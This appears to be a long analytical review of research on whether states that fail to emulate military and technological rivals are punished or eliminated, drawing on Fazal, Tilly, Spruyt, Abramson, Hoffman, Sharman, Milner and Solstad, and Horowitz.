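Fazal attributes the fall in violent state deaths after 1945 to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states ought not to take another state's territory by force. President Woodrow Wilson promoted it after the First World War, although he ignored appeals from Egyptians and Indians. After the Second World War, the United States helped write it into the United Nations Charter and had the power to enforce it. Newly independent countries put similar commitments into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. Some governments complied because they wanted no more land, some because they had come to find conquest unthinkable, and others because they feared wars over territory or punishment for starting one.

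States still interfered with one another despite the norm. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and installed a government of its choosing, but annexed almost nothing. North Vietnam did absorb South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out.

Several other things changed around 1945. Nuclear weapons made a major war potentially suicidal, and Fazal accepts that they gave the great powers a reason to avoid one. She also thinks growing trade made conquest less profitable, because a country could buy what it had once needed to seize. Her statistical model can't separate these causes from the norm, because it compares the years before and after 1945. The 94% fall in risk therefore includes the effect of everything that changed around then.

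Nationalism may also help explain the decline in state deaths after 1945, since people who identify strongly with their own state are hard to occupy. This fits Fazal's finding that resistance helps dead states return. But nationalism also helped unite Germany and Italy, which absorbed many smaller states, and Goettlich regards it as a major reason conquest continued within Europe in the nineteenth century. Nationalism can explain the later decline only if it has protected existing borders more often than it has threatened them, and that depends on how closely borders match where each nation's people live.

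*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) challenges the norm most directly. Altman collected new data on conquest attempts and found that attempts to take whole states had declined, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large territories. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and try to avoid a war. If governments were obeying a rule against taking land, they should have become reluctant to take small pieces as well. Altman concludes that they are avoiding war, and that conquest has declined as a result.

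Gleditsch reports that in Lemke's wider data, death rates after 1945 appear to have fallen more for unrecognized territorial contenders than for sovereign states. A norm that protects recognized states should have lowered the death rate of states more, unless it also discouraged governments from crushing contenders on their own territory. Gleditsch still thinks Lemke's findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism.

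Altman's evidence seriously weakens the claim that the norm alone explains the decline. It is less damaging to the narrower claim that governments came to see conquering a whole country as unacceptable, because such conquests did become rare. Nuclear weapons explain restraint between nuclear powers and their allies well, but they do less to explain why so many weak countries without nuclear protection kept their borders.

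Whatever the cause, safer borders reduce the pressure to copy. Fazal cites work by Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend their territory. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could spend his time enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbors out. Waltz's theory predicts this behavior when failure carries little risk of conquest.

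### Whether the restraint is weakening

Fazal never expected the norm against conquest to be permanent. Soon after Russia annexed Crimea, she said in an E-International Relations interview, *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer between Russia and NATO, and that violations at the edges of the norm were very risky for the norm's future. In a March 2025 essay, which RealClearWorld excerpted as *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she described the norm as a crumbling pillar of international order. She warned that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, particularly if the transfer is internationally recognized.

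The United States has become a second source of doubt about the norm against conquest. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) argue in *Might Unmakes Right* that President Donald Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims challenge a principle dating from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. If Fazal is right that American power made the norm effective, a change in American policy could damage the norm more than Russia's invasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the legal order has been remarkably successful at preventing armed conflict between great powers and discrediting conquest, but adds that states have applied the ban on force selectively.

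Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, is less alarmed, because most borders do not depend on enforcement. He estimates that 80% of neighboring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7%, have an active dispute that has involved military force in the past two decades. He finds that new disputes become very rare once a border has been quiet for twenty years. He thinks fighting could get worse where states already dispute territory, but that a widespread breakdown of settled borders is the least likely outcome.

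Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that seizing a small area has become the usual method. This suggests that states are now more likely to lose a small area than to be destroyed. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the ban on conquest rather than abandon it, as they did when they respected colonial borders but not African states. A ban that protected only some states would leave the rest under much more pressure to keep up with their rivals.

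For now, a state that falls behind is much more likely to lose a province, an island or its influence than its independence. Counts of state deaths do not include these smaller losses.

### Copying or location?

None of these researchers set out to test whether states died because they failed to copy their rivals. Fazal's data record each state's location, its power and whether it had allies. The International System(s) Dataset adds details such as population, borders, relations with Europe and how a state ended. Neither records whether a state had adopted the leading military or administrative practices of its day.

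If copying makes states stronger, and strength keeps them alive, then stronger states should die less often. Neither Fazal nor Lemke found that they clearly do, which is some evidence against the claim that states must copy or disappear. But power is a poor measure of copying. Fazal's index of power measures quantities such as soldiers, steel and population, so a large country with an obsolete army can score higher than a small country with an excellent one.

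A proper test would need data on whether each state had adopted the practice in question in each year, and on whether it could have, since a kingdom that could not buy rifles is different from one that turned them down. Historians could assemble this for a few practices, such as conscription or a general staff, though it would be difficult to judge whether a government could have adopted them.

The test would then have to compare states in similar danger, because Waltz expected exposed states to copy soonest, and those states are also the most likely to die. Suppose 1.2% of non-copying buffer states die each year, and 0.5% of other non-copiers, which matches Fazal's ratio of 2.4. Suppose also that copying cuts the risk by a quarter in both groups, the groups are equally large, and 80% of buffers copy but only 20% of the others do. About 0.8% of copiers would then die each year, compared with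 0.64% of non-copiers. Copying would look dangerous in a comparison that ignored location, even though it reduced the risk for every state that did it.

Fazal's work does provide one thing such a test needs, a measure of exposure that avoids the circularity in Waltz's argument. She identified buffer states from maps and a list of rivalries, without considering any changes those states made to their armies.

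## Long-run histories of which kinds of state survived

Fazal's data begin in 1816, too late to include most of the European states that did not survive. By then the leagues of trading cities had dissolved, Napoleon had ended the republics of Venice and Genoa, and the bishops and abbots who once governed much of Germany had lost their lands. Most of the remaining states had fixed borders and a central government, and many scholars have concluded that war eliminated the other kinds. If they are right, selection operated for centuries, far longer than it has among modern states.

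### Tilly and the rising cost of war

The American sociologist Charles Tilly made the best-known version of this argument, writing in 1975 that war made the state and the state made war. He developed it most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). *A Millennium of European State Formation*, Stuurman's 1995 review of the book, reports its count of independent political units in Europe as over 1,000 around the years 900 to 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century.

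Tilly starts from the cost of war. Medieval knights typically owed their lord forty days of service a year. Later rulers needed paid infantry, siege guns and fortifications that could withstand them. To keep up, a ruler had to raise more money, and he had to collect it through his own officials instead of local lords who kept a share. Rulers who managed this won territory, which paid for larger armies and further wars, while those who failed lost some or all of their land.

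Winning took both money and manpower. City-states such as Florence were rich but had too few people, while the large, populous farming monarchies had little cash to tax. Britain and France did best in the long run because they combined a strong monarchy with productive cities.

Stuurman describes different outcomes for the other kinds of state. Larger states absorbed almost all the city-states between 1750 and 1850. The Dutch and Swiss federations survived but turned themselves into more centralized national states in the same period, and every multi-ethnic empire except Russia broke up during the long nineteenth century. Only the city-states clearly fit a story of selection by stronger neighbors.

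Even the city-states failed for reasons other than refusing to copy. Florence could hire gunners and build modern walls, but it could not match France's population. So even if Tilly's account is entirely correct, it is weaker evidence that states are punished for not copying than it first appears.

Stuurman accepts only a weak version of Tilly's theory, in which the demands of war and the local mix of money and force are necessary to explain why Europe had the kinds of state it did, but not sufficient, as a strong version would claim. The reason is largely the history of parliaments. Tilly thought that expensive wars strengthened representative assemblies by forcing rulers to bargain with their subjects. But military effort weakened the assemblies in France and Prussia, while England's Parliament grew stronger and, after 1688, directed the wars itself. Successful states therefore fought one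 another for centuries under quite different constitutions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes states grow alike, at least in their forms of government.

Tilly's figures also depend on what counts as a state. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* says the number fell from as many as 500 in 1500 to 30 four centuries later. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites Tilly's estimate of 200 in 1500 and 25 in 1918. Much of the disagreement is about the Holy Roman Empire, whose hundreds of principalities, abbeys and free cities owed allegiance to an emperor but often taxed, fought and made alliances on their own.

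### Why the Hanseatic League lost

In 1300 it was far from obvious that territorial states would displace city-states and city-leagues. Venice in the mid-fifteenth century had 60% more revenue than France, and by some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000. In *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, Spruyt (1994) asked why territorial states nevertheless prevailed. Size alone explains this poorly, since the Dutch Republic, a leading power of the seventeenth century, had about as many people as Venice, and England matched France quite well with 40% of its population.

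Spruyt's explanation begins with internal organization. The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, could not control its members. When England complained of piracy by some of them, the League answered that it had no power over individual towns. Kings were better placed to standardize coins, weights and laws, which made trade cheaper and gave them more to tax. Italian city-states were more unified than the League, but the ruling city treated the towns under it somewhat like colonies. Venice's subjects called it the city of three thousand tyrants, and subject towns often sided with foreign invaders.

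People noticed these differences and acted on them. German princes copied the administration and laws of territorial states. Towns left the League for a prince's protection or declared themselves states. Italian reformers took Frederick the Great's Prussia and Catherine the Great's Russia as their models. A form of government can disappear in this way without anyone conquering it, and Spruyt notes that no particular military defeat ended the League.

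He also argues that territorial rulers preferred to deal with their own kind. At the Westphalia negotiations, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, the princes refused to recognize the League. They did admit Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as separate cities, although each was weaker than the League, so weakness cannot have been the reason for excluding it. A city with borders and a government could commit itself to a treaty, but the League had no borders and couldn't commit its members. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, propose a different motive. In their model, rulers who respect one another's borders act like a cartel, because they stop competing to govern the same people and can keep taxes high.

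Being denied recognition is a kind of punishment that Waltz's market comparison leaves out. The League suffered partly because its competitors would not negotiate with it. Waltz's example of the Bolshevik diplomats is a closer parallel to this than his market comparison. Recognition also explains how tiny states could last for centuries among much stronger ones.

Spruyt's argument overlaps with Tilly's more than it first appears to. He writes that unity and an integrated economy were prerequisites for success in war, so his first mechanism partly explains why some states fought better. The Dutch Republic is also a difficult case for him, because it had no formal sovereign. He replies that Amsterdam effectively ran the country, but Venice dominated its territory too, and he counts Venice among the failures.

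Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* (2007) later added an objection about timing. Norman and French kings had already improved their administration by the thirteenth century, before gunpowder transformed war. If better government came first, it may have made the new armies possible, and historians who treat the armies as the cause have the order of events partly backward.

### Did small states really disappear?

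Tilly and Spruyt both drew on well-known cases, but Scott Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), tried to map every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counted a political unit as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could collect taxes and had a single executive. By these rules the towns of the Hanseatic League were states and the League itself was something like an international organization, so its collapse does not count as the death of a state.

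In Abramson's data, the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 to roughly 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometers, which seems to support Tilly, but a few very large states such as Russia pull up the average. The number of states fell by only 18% between 1490 and 1790, from 263 to 215, although war was supposedly eliminating unfit states during those three centuries.

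Abramson then estimated how a state's risk of ending varied with its size, using the same kind of survival model as Fazal. Larger states were *more* likely to end. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. He found no sign that this pattern changed when guns and professional armies spread.

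Abramson's explanation is economic. Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire soldiers and buy cannon, so having little territory was not a great handicap. Small states multiplied in the urban belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, while large ones formed where towns were scarce. Because independence may itself help cities attract trade and grow, he needed a cause of urban growth that politics could not have influenced. He used random variations in climate that made some places better for growing cereals and so able to support more people. Urban growth from this cause still led to more and smaller states.

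Cederman and colleagues objected that Abramson had tested a theory about war without using data on wars. They combined his maps with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790 and recorded who took land from whom in each five-year period. They counted a gain as war-related only if the two states had fought on opposite sides. This rule probably understates the role of war, because land that a weak state gave up under threat counts as a peaceful transfer.

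They also measured size by squaring each state's share of Europe's territory and adding up the results, which gives the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. That chance rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, equivalent to going from about eleven equally sized states to just over four.

Europe's land could become more concentrated even as its typical state shrank. A continent with ten equal states has a concentration score of 0.10. If it later has two states with 30% of the land each and forty with 1% each, the score rises to 0.18, although there are more than four times as many states and the typical one is a tenth of its former size. Abramson's results describe small states like the forty in this example, while those of Cederman and colleagues describe large ones like the other two.

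Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war. The Habsburgs expanded first through marriage and later by conquering Ottoman land, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting. Across all pairs of states, larger states gained much more from smaller ones in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had won land in earlier wars tended to win more. This last result held when Cederman and colleagues compared each pair only with itself at other times, but it did not clearly hold when they did the same for single states. The evidence that conquest leads to further conquest is therefore good but not uniform.

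Cederman and colleagues largely resolve the puzzle of the fragile large states by separating wartime from peacetime endings, which Abramson had combined. Small states were more likely to end in wartime, while large ones were more likely to end in peacetime, often because two ruling families merged. They still found little support for a drastic process in which conquest eliminated one kind of state, and they acknowledge that such data can't fully separate cause from effect, since large states started more wars and wars made them larger.

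Small states may also have lasted better as a type than individually. Works in Progress' *From the vault*, which combines maps with the populations of 2,206 European cities, reports that the average state with at least one city survived less than a century. If the risk was steady, more than 1% of such states ended each year. New ones replaced many of them, often when a ruler divided his lands. Abramson gives the example of the German county of Nassau, which two brothers split in 1255. One half split into three in 1303, and one of those three had conquered the other two by 1394. Inheritance kept dividing states that conquest had enlarged, which makes it hard for selection to have a lasting effect.

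Neither data set records whether states copied their rivals. Cederman and colleagues do mention Peter the Great, who westernized Russia's army after fighting the Swedes and went on to make further conquests. But they also describe the Habsburg and Russian empires, which gained the most territory before 1790, as relatively backward and slow to introduce direct rule. Size, weak neighbors and room to expand evidently made up for a good deal of backwardness.

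### Defeat without disappearance in Latin America

Nineteenth-century Latin America is useful for studying how defeat affects a state's institutions because the losers survived. When the winner absorbs the loser, nobody can observe that effect. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that the result of a war matters more for the state than the fighting does. In an earlier article, published in 2021, he compared how state capacity developed in the region's winners and losers between 1865 and 1913, and found that the losers fell behind.

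Schenoni's explanation is that governments preparing for war raise taxes, build armies and take power from provincial elites, who resent it. The new institutions last if the country wins, because victory seems to prove the government right, but defeat discredits them and allows the elites who opposed them to take them apart. After Chile beat Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883), the Chilean state grew stronger while Peru's weakened. Schenoni adds that defeated states are hard to rebuild unless a new external threat appears.

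This is good evidence of punishment without state death, as Waltz's comparison with oligopolies predicts. But some of the difference between winners and losers comes from what the winners took. Chile seized the nitrate fields of the Atacama Desert from Peru and Bolivia, and taxes on nitrate exports supported its government for decades. Losing those fields would have made Peru poorer even if defeat had not discredited anybody.

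A state could copy a great deal from others and still lose. Before its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay (1864–1870), Paraguay had hired British engineers, built a railway and an iron foundry, and raised an unusually large army for its population. It then suffered one of the worst defeats in modern history. It was outnumbered, and its president, Francisco Solano López, had chosen his enemies very badly.

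### Europeans overseas

By 1914 Europeans had gained control of 84% of the world's land. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, who gives this figure in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), attributes their success to centuries of fighting one another. He describes war between European rulers as a tournament in which both sides spend heavily and only one wins the prize.

In his model, two rulers each decide whether to compete for a prize worth *P*, which might be land, trade or glory. Competing requires a fixed cost *b*, such as setting up a tax system or a navy. Each then chooses how much military effort to make, at a cost per unit of *c*₁ for the ruler who can mobilize more cheaply and *c*₂ for the other. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. Both find it worth fighting only if

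*P*/*b* ≥ (1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

If the two rulers have equal mobilizing costs, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost for both to compete. If one ruler's mobilizing costs are three times the other's, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost, or the weaker ruler stays out. Sustained war therefore needs valuable prizes and fairly well-matched rivals. When both rulers compete, their total effort is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), so it is greatest when the prize is large and mobilizing costs are low for both.

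Hoffman then adds learning. Each unit of effort brings a chance of finding a better weapon or tactic, and rivals soon copy whatever works. Western European rulers fought constantly, taxed heavily, could easily borrow from their neighbors, and used gunpowder, which still had plenty of room for improvement. Hoffman argues that China, Japan, India and the Ottoman Empire each lacked at least one of these conditions for long periods. China often had no rival of similar strength, and its main enemies were nomadic horsemen, against whom early guns were of limited use.

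This mechanism can work without any state being destroyed. Hoffman points out that the rulers of major European powers rarely lost their thrones after a defeat abroad, which is one reason they kept fighting. In his model, Europe's armies improve because the same rulers compete repeatedly and copy one another. If he is right, Waltz's claim about emulation can be true of early modern Europe even if selection had very little effect.

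In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the facts that Hoffman is explaining. He argues that Europeans had no decisive military advantage over the major powers of Asia and Africa before the nineteenth century. The large, drilled armies that fought in Europe hardly ever went overseas. Expeditions often consisted of a few hundred men, frequently working for private companies, who relied on local allies and usually deferred to strong rulers. In the Americas, epidemics also helped them. When they challenged a strong state, they often lost. Moroccan forces destroyed a Portuguese army and killed its king in 1578, the Chinese commander Koxinga took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662, and the English East India Company had to beg the Mughal emperor's pardon after a failed war in the 1680s.

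Sharman also doubts that military competition could work the way Hoffman and Waltz suppose. Armies can't easily learn what wins wars, because wars are infrequent, many things affect the result, and conditions have often changed by the time anyone works out the lesson. Selection could spread effective methods without learning, but he thinks too few states died for that. He also objects to ending the history around 1900. European empires collapsed within a few decades of the Second World War, and Western armies lost in Algeria and Vietnam despite having far better equipment.

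Other historians think Europeans had more of an advantage than Sharman allows. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Tonio Andrade agrees that East Asian armies could match Europeans on land in the seventeenth century, but he thinks Europeans had better warships and fortresses. When Koxinga brought about 25,000 men to Taiwan, a Dutch fort with little more than a thousand defenders held out for nine months before surrendering, longer than a garrison that size normally would.

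People often join the side they expect to win, so having local allies doesn't prove military weakness either. The East India Company took control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765, before Sharman thinks Europeans had a decisive advantage. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and Indian taxes soon paid for them, which supports his view that this was hardly a simple European victory. But several Indian rulers then hired European officers to train their own infantry, apparently because they thought European methods were worth copying.

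Hoffman's evidence also suggests that Sharman is too pessimistic about learning. Guns became cheaper relative to other goods, and European infantry fired much faster in 1750 than in 1600. A gunmaker can quickly test a cheaper musket and a sergeant can time his men, but a general may never know why he won a war. Armies could therefore get better at the measurable parts of fighting while remaining confused about strategy.

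Small European states disappeared at a high rate, though often for reasons unrelated to their armies. Other states lost territory but survived. The Habsburgs drove the Ottomans out of Hungary after 1683, but the Ottoman Empire lasted for more than two centuries afterward. Sharman's criticism is strongest against the idea that competition eliminated badly run great powers, because that hardly ever happened.

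If Sharman is broadly right about Asia, its major states suffered little for ignoring European methods between about 1500 and 1750. When the penalty came, it came quickly, after a long period in which ignoring those methods had seemed sensible.

### The trouble with studying survivors

All these histories are vulnerable to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states build modern armies, and that one state in ten survives whether or not it has one. Probably about eight of the ten survivors will have modern armies. A historian who studies only those ten may well conclude that the armies saved them, without seeing that about 72 other states with modern armies disappeared.

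Abramson criticizes Tilly's tradition because he finds the expected effects of war only in the relatively small set of states from which its scholars developed their theories. The surviving records have the same bias. The digital atlases he started from left out many small principalities, bishoprics and city-states, so he had to add them by hand from older maps. Without them, the typical state would have looked larger and Tilly's account more convincing. Cederman and colleagues also moved from the four great powers to the full set of states to avoid relying on winners.

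The bias can hide punishment as well as exaggerate it. If a victorious state annexes the neighbor it has ruined, the neighbor drops out of later comparisons, leaving only the losers that suffered less. Schenoni thinks this is why the effects of defeat are hard to see in Europe and easier in Latin America.

A history's conclusions also depend on when it stops. Cederman and colleagues' measure of concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and briefly reached about 0.37 during the Second World War. A historian writing in 1942 could have argued that European competition had to end in a single empire. By the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, the measure had fallen to 0.17, and Europe was about as divided as in the early seventeenth century.

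## Statistical studies of how fast states adopt new technology

Governments and companies have long counted things like railway track, telephones and tractors. Unlike the data on conquest and state death, these counts show which technologies each country adopted. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) uses nearly two centuries of them to test whether countries adopt new technology faster when international competition is stronger.

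This study was designed to explain waves of adoption, periods when many countries took up many technologies quickly, rather than why some countries moved faster than others. Waltz expected pressure to depend on each state's exposure as well as on the system all states share, so even a perfect result would support only part of his argument.

### A government between lobbyists and rivals

Milner and Solstad cite estimates that foreign technology accounts for about 90% of technology-based productivity growth in most countries. A government that wants to keep up therefore mainly has to let new technology in. The people who stand to lose from it usually object, and governments can protect them with monopolies, import restrictions or safety standards that are impossible to meet. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, whose data Milner and Solstad use, attributed about half the observed variation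 in the spread of technology to lobbying.

In Milner and Solstad's model, a government weighs this opposition against danger from abroad. It chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from 0 (blocking it) to 1. Firms that would lose from the technology offer the government money or votes to limit its support, and consumers offer the same to increase it. More support means more adoption, which makes the country stronger. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between −γ and γ. Each side either backs down or escalates. Evenly matched states both escalate because each has a fair chance of winning. If one state is much weaker, it backs down. Backing down and losing both hurt everyone in the country.

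In equilibrium, the government chooses the level of support *s* that maximizes

3*V*(*s*) + *F*(*s*) + *C*(*s*)

*V* is the expected outcome of disputes with other states, *F* is what firms get from the technology, and *C* is what consumers get. As support rises, *F* falls and *C* rises. *V* counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all fear defeat, and the firms and consumers adjust their offers to the government accordingly.

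Extra support improves *V* at a rate of *p*/2γ. The government therefore increases its support until the firms' extra losses exceed the consumers' extra gains by 3*p*/2γ. If disputes become twice as likely, or if γ falls by half, the government will override twice as much domestic opposition. The spread, γ, matters because a small gain in strength helps only against states of roughly similar strength, and more states are similar in strength when power is evenly distributed.

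This is close to Waltz's reasoning, but it adds the domestic losers he left out. Milner and Solstad treat rivals' strength as fixed, so their model doesn't cover the case where every state adopts the same technology and none gains an advantage. They also assume that the country is close enough in strength to its likely opponents for new technology to make a difference. A state much weaker than all of them would have to give in even after building a few railways, so it would have no security reason to upset its canal owners. Gennaioli and Voth concluded that divided states in early modern Europe gave up competing for a similar reason, whereas Milner and Solstad expect competition to push all countries to adopt new technology.

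### Twenty technologies, 1820 to 2008

The data cover nearly 160 countries and twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors, electricity and television. Milner and Solstad started from Comin and Hobijn's records and added about 16,000 observations for the years since 1990. For each technology in each country, they calculated the yearly growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country would not seem technologically backward for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

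Their measure of competition is system concentration, which shows how unequally states share material power in a given year. It starts from each state's average share of the world total of six things: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. The formula then combines the shares of all *n* states:

concentration = √[(sum of the squared shares − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

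The score is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. If two large states hold 30% each and forty small states hold 1% each, the score is about 0.41. If five large states hold 12% each alongside the same forty small states, it is about 0.23. The actual score ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period.

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when concentration was lower. At the average concentration of 0.28, use per person grew by 4.26% a year, a rate that doubles use in about 16 years. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24, expected growth was 5.6% a year, which doubles use in about 12 years. A comparable change in a country's level of democracy, or in whether it was at war, made much less difference.

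The pattern appeared among major and minor powers, and both inside and outside Europe. It was about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, the two technologies they thought least useful in a conflict. That fits a security motive, although a comparison based on excluding only two technologies is weak evidence. Countries also responded more to their neighbors' adoption when power was less concentrated, which is the nearest thing in the study to a direct observation of emulation.

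The finding could be circular, because steel and energy use are signs of technology as well as components of power. Milner and Solstad recalculated concentration without them and found a slightly larger effect. The result also held when they left each country's own power out of its score.

### Eighty thousand observations, 188 years

Concentration has only one value per year, which every country shares, so Milner and Solstad have 82,567 observations but at most 188 values of their main variable. Their margins of error allow for repeated observations of the same technology in the same country, but not for events that affect many countries in the same year, such as a financial crisis. This makes the country-level results look more precise than they are.

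Milner and Solstad also ran the analysis on yearly world averages, which avoids counting the same year thousands of times.

| Data | Observations | Extra yearly growth if concentration falls by 0.04 | Variation the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each technology in each country and year | 82,567 | 1.3 percentage points | 9% |
| World average for each year | 188 | 1.4 percentage points | 40% |
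| World average, allowing for the spread of democracy | 188 | 0.9 percentage points | 64% |

The model explains far more of the variation in the second row because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to each country. In the first row, which treats countries individually, concentration alone accounts for only about 1% of the variation, judging by the standard deviations Milner and Solstad report. Knowing how the world's power is distributed would therefore hardly help anyone predict whether a particular country will build railways next year.

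The third row shows a bigger problem. Controlling for one slow trend, the world's average level of democracy, cut the estimated effect by more than a third. Literacy, trade and the cost of shipping machinery also changed slowly over these two centuries and might explain some of the remaining effect. Consecutive years also resemble one another, so 188 years provide far fewer than 188 independent tests.

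Milner and Solstad used Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series helps to predict another series better than the second series' own past does alone. Past concentration of power helped to predict adoption in every version of the test, with lags of up to four years, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. Faster adoption is therefore unlikely to have been spreading power more evenly among states in the short run. A third cause could still have affected concentration first and adoption later. The world wars are a good candidate, since they left a few countries with most of the world's power and many others too poor to buy telephones. But the result held when Milner and Solstad controlled for the five years after each world war, and also for the Cold War.

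Even if concentration does affect adoption, countries might adopt faster in a competitive world because technology is easier to buy, rather than out of fear. When many strong states compete, it is harder for them to agree to withhold technology, and each can gain by selling to its rivals' enemies. Milner and Solstad acknowledge this possibility and note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

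Waltz's claim about exposure gets much less support. Milner and Solstad included a measure of local threat, based on the growth of military spending by a country's neighbors and by the great powers, with nearer powers counting more. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with only about a quarter of a percentage point more growth in technology adoption. Military spending is a rough measure of danger, and local threats were not their main subject. Still, if exposed states copy soonest, local threats should probably matter more than the worldwide distribution of power.

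The study also doesn't record whether countries that adopted slowly in competitive periods later lost wars, territory or influence. And most of the technologies are civilian. Tractors can free men to serve in an army, but farmers mostly bought them to plow. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that countries adopt technology faster in competitive times, but it is no evidence that slow adopters suffered for it.

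### Sweden's first railways

Milner and Solstad use Sweden to show how foreign danger can lead a government to change its policy. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had twice obtained royal permission to build them with private capital, but failed both times. An earlier state project, the Göta Canal, had been expensive and unprofitable. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera.

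The Crimean War began in October 1853, and it dominated the Swedish parliamentary session that opened the following month. Parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government gave a naval engineering officer, Colonel Nils Ericson, sweeping powers to plan the main lines, with defense in mind. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

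The timing makes a real security motive likely, even though politicians seeking public money have good reason to call their project a defense measure. The danger had changed, while speakers already took the military usefulness of railways for granted.

The Swedish case is weaker evidence for the effect of system concentration, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. Milner and Solstad estimate that a fall of this size would add less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. Swedish politicians were reacting to a war that involved Russia, their most powerful neighbor, so their decision fits Waltz's idea of exposure better than it fits a theory about the whole system. Sweden had also gone without a railway network for decades while other countries built theirs, and had not been attacked.

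### Money and organization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz asked why some states adopt an innovation and others do not, a question Milner and Solstad later set aside. His answer, adoption-capacity theory, is that adoption depends on how much money the innovation costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. A navy may be able to afford a new kind of ship but be unwilling to retrain its officers, rewrite its plans and promote different people.

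| | Little organizational change | Much organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads widely | Flexible organizations adopt it, often young ones |
| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt it | Very few states adopt it |

States that cannot adopt an innovation can instead ally with a state that has it, find a way to counter it, or stay out of the competition. Waltz also allowed for these choices, but Horowitz's theory gives a better idea of when states will make them.

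Aircraft carriers are his main example of an innovation that requires both a lot of money and a lot of organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the United States and Japan soon built their own. Besides the ship, a carrier force needs aircraft, escorts, skilled pilots and admirals willing to stop treating battleships as the center of the fleet. By 1945 every navy had seen in the Pacific war what carriers could do, but none has since matched the American carrier fleet. China commissioned its first carrier only in 2012.

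The Soviet Union had the money and plenty of naval experts but never built a comparable carrier, according to a summary of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in the Emirati military magazine *Al Jundi*. It put much of its effort into submarines and long-range missiles that could threaten American carriers. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands all operated carriers after the Second World War but later gave them up and relied on their alliances with the United States, and none of them lost territory as a result.

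Horowitz also studied Admiral John Fisher's reforms of the British navy in the early twentieth century. Their most famous product was HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with more heavy guns than any before it, which entered service in 1906. Such ships were very expensive, but a navy that already had battleships could keep many of its bases, crews and career paths. About ten navies had dreadnoughts by the end of 1914, including Brazil's, which bought them from British shipyards. Organization still mattered. France had once had the second-strongest navy but fell behind, partly because its ministers and admirals had argued for years about whether to build battleships at all. It then moved most of its fleet to the Mediterranean and relied on Britain to guard its northern coast.

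Both kinds of ship were expensive and had proved themselves, but the one that required less reorganization spread much faster. The comparison is persuasive, but two cases can't separate the effect of organization from other possible causes. Carriers are most useful to states that want to fight far from home, and many states don't. The Soviet Union was mainly a land power, and its leaders disagreed about whether they wanted carriers.

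The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli found the same difficulty in Horowitz's statistical work on suicide bombing. Horowitz had studied 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which used suicide attacks, and concluded that younger groups adopted the method more readily because they were more flexible. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), Gilli and Gilli objected that he had assumed every group wanted to use suicide attacks, so he counted every group that didn't use them as unable to. He had also measured each group's age up to 2006, even if it had disbanded long before, so his result showed only that recently founded groups used the method more. Of the 41 groups, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and may have chosen suicide bombing from the start because others had shown its effect.

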